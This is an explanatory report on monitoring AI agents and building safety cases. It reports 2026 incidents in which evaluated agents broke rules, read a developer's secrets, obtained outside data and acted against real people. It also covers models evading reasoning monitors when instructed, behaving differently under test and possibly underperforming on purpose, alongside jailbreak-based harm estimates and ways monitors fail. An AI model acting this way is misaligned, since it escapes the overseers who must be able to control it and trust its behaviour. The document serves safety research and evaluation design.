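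The 2026 incidents do not show that the models had hostile aims. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour largely to cheating on difficult tests. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task may leave its reasoning visible, while one that means to harm its developer has more reason to hide it.

The Zero Energy results that AISI announced in December leave the same gap, because the network had no security team and only automated protection on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

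### What the organisations changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. The requirement directly addresses the absence of monitors in July.

The company also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when the agents could continue unless someone saw a reason to stop them. The new rule's success will depend on which alerts count as severe, because most alarms are likely to be false and staff may come under pressure to clear them quickly.

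If responders had followed this rule on July 19, they would have paused the agents more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. The rule would help less against a single quick act. On July 11, for example, an agent obtained internal information from Hugging Face three minutes after setting up its attack. OpenAI is working on systems that would end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

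Anthropic has promised to expand continuous monitoring of its evaluation transcripts and check its testing partners more rigorously. AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

### What incident reports leave out

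Incident reports include only the evasions that somebody detected, so the public record doesn't show whether a monitor catches nine evasions in ten or one in ten. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it requires a known number of attempts against a working monitor, and no such number is available for these incidents.

Monitoring may well have missed other incidents. Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for months, although the company says the models were just trying to complete their tasks. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors when instructed to. Searching old transcripts can uncover some missed cases, but it is also a form of monitoring and can miss the same things. METR had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

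Most of the evidence on how monitoring performed comes from the organisations whose monitoring failed. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident or the fixes it planned. METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

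## How strong a conclusion the record supports

Nobody knows how often a model has tried to evade a working monitor, so jailbreaks are still the larger body of evidence about attacks on AI defences. Developers can already use red-team results to estimate how much harm people might do with a chatbot. Much of that method depends on the attackers being human, which limits what a company can learn from it about a misaligned model.

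### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument for an imaginary developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to help with serious harm from those based on measures to control it. Because its model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer needs the second kind and has to show that expected harm stays below a threshold with the safeguards in place. It worries about novices who work alone, have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

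The developer starts by measuring the effort needed to get harmful requests answered. Experts write a set of requests that a malicious user might make, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). The results give a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. When red-teamers would have lost an account, the developer tells them so instead of banning them, and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate red team has measured.

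The next step turns hours into harm:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards affect only *p*(*t*). If an attacker could make *Q* useful requests a day without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

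*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*).

In words, the attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer.

For example, suppose an attacker needs 30 days to get enough answers from a model without safeguards. Ten people try each year, and half of those still trying give up every 30 days. Without safeguards, five would succeed each year. If jailbreaking adds 60 days, only 1.25 would succeed on average. The safeguards prevent three quarters of the successes even though everyone who persists for 90 days gets through. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra 60 days, the number returns to five.

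The developer therefore keeps testing after release. Its red team looks for new jailbreaks wherever an attacker might, including on black markets. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains its safeguards on the jailbreaks the team finds. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, but they tested it in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and nobody can fix it. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from expert judgement.

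Some jailbreaks also help attackers much more than others. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Such ratings could allow more realistic estimates of harm than a count of jailbreaks.

In this kind of safety case, a new jailbreak changes the estimate of how much effort an attack takes. The case fails only if the resulting estimate of harm is too high.

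### Safeguards as a source of delay

AISI also accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so somebody will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. But strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous ability exists or is coming, but attackers can't yet easily use it. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare.

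In cybersecurity, a closed model's safeguards may give defenders little time to prepare. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, the gap is a rough upper limit on how long a closed model's safeguards can keep its abilities from attackers after release. Defenders have more time if they anticipate an ability before the closed model is released.

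The delay can be shorter still if another closed model is easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers stopped by one model could look for another that will work. A monitored model can't choose a different company's monitor, so one company's weak monitoring doesn't directly undermine another's. But a model may end up somewhere with less monitoring within the same company, as OpenAI's agents did in the July evaluations.

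Monitoring could also give researchers more time to discover that a model is misaligned, if the model holds back because it expects to be caught. But they can't tell how much time they have. AISI can estimate the adaptation buffer by comparing published models, whereas a misaligned model might act as soon as it gets a good opportunity, and the company might not recognise the opportunity beforehand.

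### A misaligned model as the attacker

Making jailbreaks take more time and money prevents harm from misuse because people give up. A model trying to evade monitoring doesn't run out of time or money, and a company may keep it working for months. But people can stop it if they notice its failed attempts. A safety case for monitoring would therefore have to measure how many failed attempts the model can make before people stop it, rather than how many hours an attacker is willing to spend.

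The misuse case also requires red-teamers more competent than the attackers. A developer can meet this requirement by hiring experts to play novices. But when the attacker is its own best model, the developer may have nobody more competent, and if it uses that model as the red team, it can't be sure the model is trying. Clymer and colleagues advise against giving red-teamers shares in the company, because they would gain from the model's release and might not try hard to break its safeguards. A misaligned model has a similar conflict of interest, since it may benefit if a weak monitor appears strong.

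Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption in 2025, partly by arguing that a misaligned model would be unlikely to have the goal of helping novices cause large-scale harm. They also thought that language models could not yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. In its sketches of safety cases for more dangerous models, Anthropic assumes that developers can't rule out that the model could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring.

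The evidence from current models is mixed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often adjusted their behaviour to suit what they thought a test was about. Surprisingly, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. This is reassuring about ordinary misbehaviour, but a model hiding a harmful goal would have a reason to behave well in the tests and worse afterwards.

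Repairing safeguards after a break works only if somebody notices the break and the damage is tolerable. Both conditions held in some recent cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that staff saw while using a new model internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar response after AISI's agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its security and resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident.

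These repairs are good evidence that organisations can learn from failures they survive, but the repairs would be little help against a model whose first success is disastrous or goes unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for misuse. The kind of case they present is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open what to do about harms that happen too quickly for a developer to respond.

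Withdrawing a model from its users is also a weaker last resort against misalignment than against misuse, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company without having any outside users. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for justifying systems after development instead of considering hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism is especially relevant to monitoring, because a company's staff may have been using a model for months by the time the company writes a safety case for its release.

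Finally, reducing the average number of successes can help much less if one success is enough. Suppose a model gets 100 independent attempts and better monitoring cuts its chance of success on each from 5% to 1.25%. The expected number of successes falls by three quarters, from 5 to 1.25, as in the misuse example. But the chance of at least one success falls only from 99% to 72%. To bring that chance below 10%, the company would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1%, or keep it at 1.25% and allow the model no more than eight attempts.

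### Updating from even odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the persistence of jailbreaks should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the claim is true / chance of the record if the claim is false).

The record is that people keep finding jailbreaks despite years of work on safeguards. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The calculation starts from even odds for convenience and leaves out all other evidence.

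Suppose the record is 98% likely if the existence claim is true, meaning the monitor would miss some harmful action, and 10% likely if it is false. A monitor with no gaps would mean somebody had learned to build a language model that attackers can't fool, at least for this task. Developers would probably have used the same method to protect chatbots, and jailbreaks would have become rare. The 10% allows for a method that works only for monitors. The likelihood ratio is 9.8, which raises the probability of the existence claim from 50% to about 91%.

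The use claim is that a monitored model will carry out such an action before anyone catches and stops it. Suppose the record is again 98% likely if this is true, but 90% likely if it is false. The second figure is high because people would probably keep jailbreaking chatbots even if companies could catch misaligned models. Chatbot users can try again after a failure, share methods and open new accounts, and none of this depends on how well a company watches its own agents. The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so the probability of the use claim rises from 50% to about 52%.

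The persistence of jailbreaks can therefore be strong evidence that monitors have gaps and almost no evidence that models will get through them.

### The case for a larger update

A pessimist can reply that 90% is too high because jailbreaks and evaded monitors share a cause. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. If language models are easy to fool as chatbots, they may be easy to fool as monitors too. On this view, if monitors held up, it would probably be because developers had made language models much harder to fool, which would also make jailbreaks less common. If the record is only 50% likely when monitors hold up, the likelihood ratio is 1.96, and the probability of the use claim rises to about 66%.

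The table adds two other starting points, because few people begin at exactly 50%.

| Claim and view | Record's likelihood if true / if false | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | 98% / 10% | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| Use claim, jailbreaks would persist either way | 98% / 90% | 21% | 52% | 81% |
| Use claim, failures share a cause | 98% / 50% | 33% | 66% | 89% |

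The disagreement between 90% and 50% is about why monitors would work if they did. One possible reason is that language models have become hard to fool in general. The other is that the monitored model's situation is difficult, for example because it gets few attempts or because reviewers stop it after an alarm. Let *s* be the probability that monitors work for the first reason, given that they work. If persistent jailbreaks are 10% likely in that case and 98% likely otherwise, then

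chance of the record if the use claim is false = *s* × 10% + (1 − *s*) × 98%.

Someone who puts the figure at 90%, which corresponds to an *s* of about 9%, thinks that if monitors work, it would nearly always be because of the monitored model's situation. At 50%, *s* is about 55%, and the reason would more often than not be that language models are hard to fool.

Which view is more reasonable depends on how the company uses its monitor. If the monitor blocks an action, explains why and lets the agent try again with no person involved, the agent is in much the same position as a jailbreaker. The monitor is then very unlikely to succeed unless it is hard to fool, and the pessimist's figure is plausible. If the company gives the agent no feedback, has people investigate alarms and withdraws the model after a serious attempt, a monitor that is fairly easy to fool might still be good enough, so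 a figure closer to 90% makes more sense.

A ratio much higher than two is hard to justify for a company of the second kind. It would require *s* to be well above one half, which would mean that the limits on attempts and the human reviewers rarely changed the outcome. Someone could still think that monitors will probably fail, but mostly for reasons other than jailbreaks.

The calculation treats the whole record as one piece of evidence because once several people have jailbroken chatbots, another jailbreak is likely whether or not monitors work, so it adds little. Applying the ratio of 1.96 separately to each of ten jailbreaks would wrongly raise even odds to more than 800 to 1.

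Jailbreaks now take much more effort to find where developers have worked hardest on their safeguards. A pessimist who thinks jailbreaks and monitor failures share a cause should expect some of this improvement to carry over to monitors. Suppose, again for illustration, that this increase in effort is 60% likely if the use claim is true and 75% likely if it is false. That multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.8 and lowers the pessimist's probability from 66% to about 61%. Someone who sees little connection between chatbots and monitors should give both the jailbreaks and the improvement less weight.

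### More informative tests

Thirty good direct tests could change the odds of the use claim far more than years of jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets past its monitor on 10% of first attempts if the claim is true and on 1% if it is false. If a red team makes 30 different, independent first attempts and all of them fail, the probability of the claim falls from 50% to about 5%, because that result has a 4% chance if the claim is true and a 74% chance if it is false. Three successes in the 30 attempts would be about 76 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and would raise the probability from 50% to about 99%.

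Failed attacks are evidence that a monitor is good only if the red team could have beaten a bad one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team was too weak to tell the two apart, so that a bad monitor would pass as easily as a good one. Thirty failures would then lower the probability that the monitor is bad only to about 25%. More attempts by the same team would hardly help, because the remaining doubt is about the team. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how the test attacks were prepared.

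A poor result on a monitoring test is usually easier to interpret than a good one. Timm and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots in their minimal standard for safeguards. A model that fails the standard lacks protection that other developers already provide, but it could pass and still be insecure. A failed monitoring test can also mislead, but mainly when the red team had help that a real model would lack.

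The red team should therefore receive about as much feedback as the monitored model would. If the company's monitor blocks commands and gives reasons, the red team should see the same messages. If the company reviews transcripts a day later and doesn't tell the model the results, the red team should get no feedback until the test is over. The red team should also know whatever the model could learn from its training data and from files it can open.

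As in any test of first attempts, each plan should count only once, and the plans need to differ. The company should pay the red team for successes so that the team has a reason to prepare thoroughly. If the red team is a model, the company should add people or models from other developers, for variety and because its own model might not use its full ability.

The test also has to include what happens after the alarm. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, reviewers recognise 90% of those as harmful, and they stop the agent in time in 70% of those cases. The company then prevents harm in only about 50% of cases, although a test of the monitor alone would have given a figure of 80%. Reviewers should receive the test cases among their ordinary alarms, without knowing which are tests, and testers should measure the time until somebody stops the agent. At OpenAI, for instance, such a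 test could show whether staff keep to the company's 30-minute limit for pausing activity after an unresolved alert.

Some existing tests meet part of this description. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. Recorded incidents are real but static. AISI's Zero Energy network let the models adapt, but a version with a security team on duty would be much more relevant to the use claim.

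Results will also go out of date. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, wrote in a personal comment that AIs that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught now, but that oversight may get harder. AISI's more recent tests support that concern. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A company would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model, preferably before giving the model much access to the company's systems.
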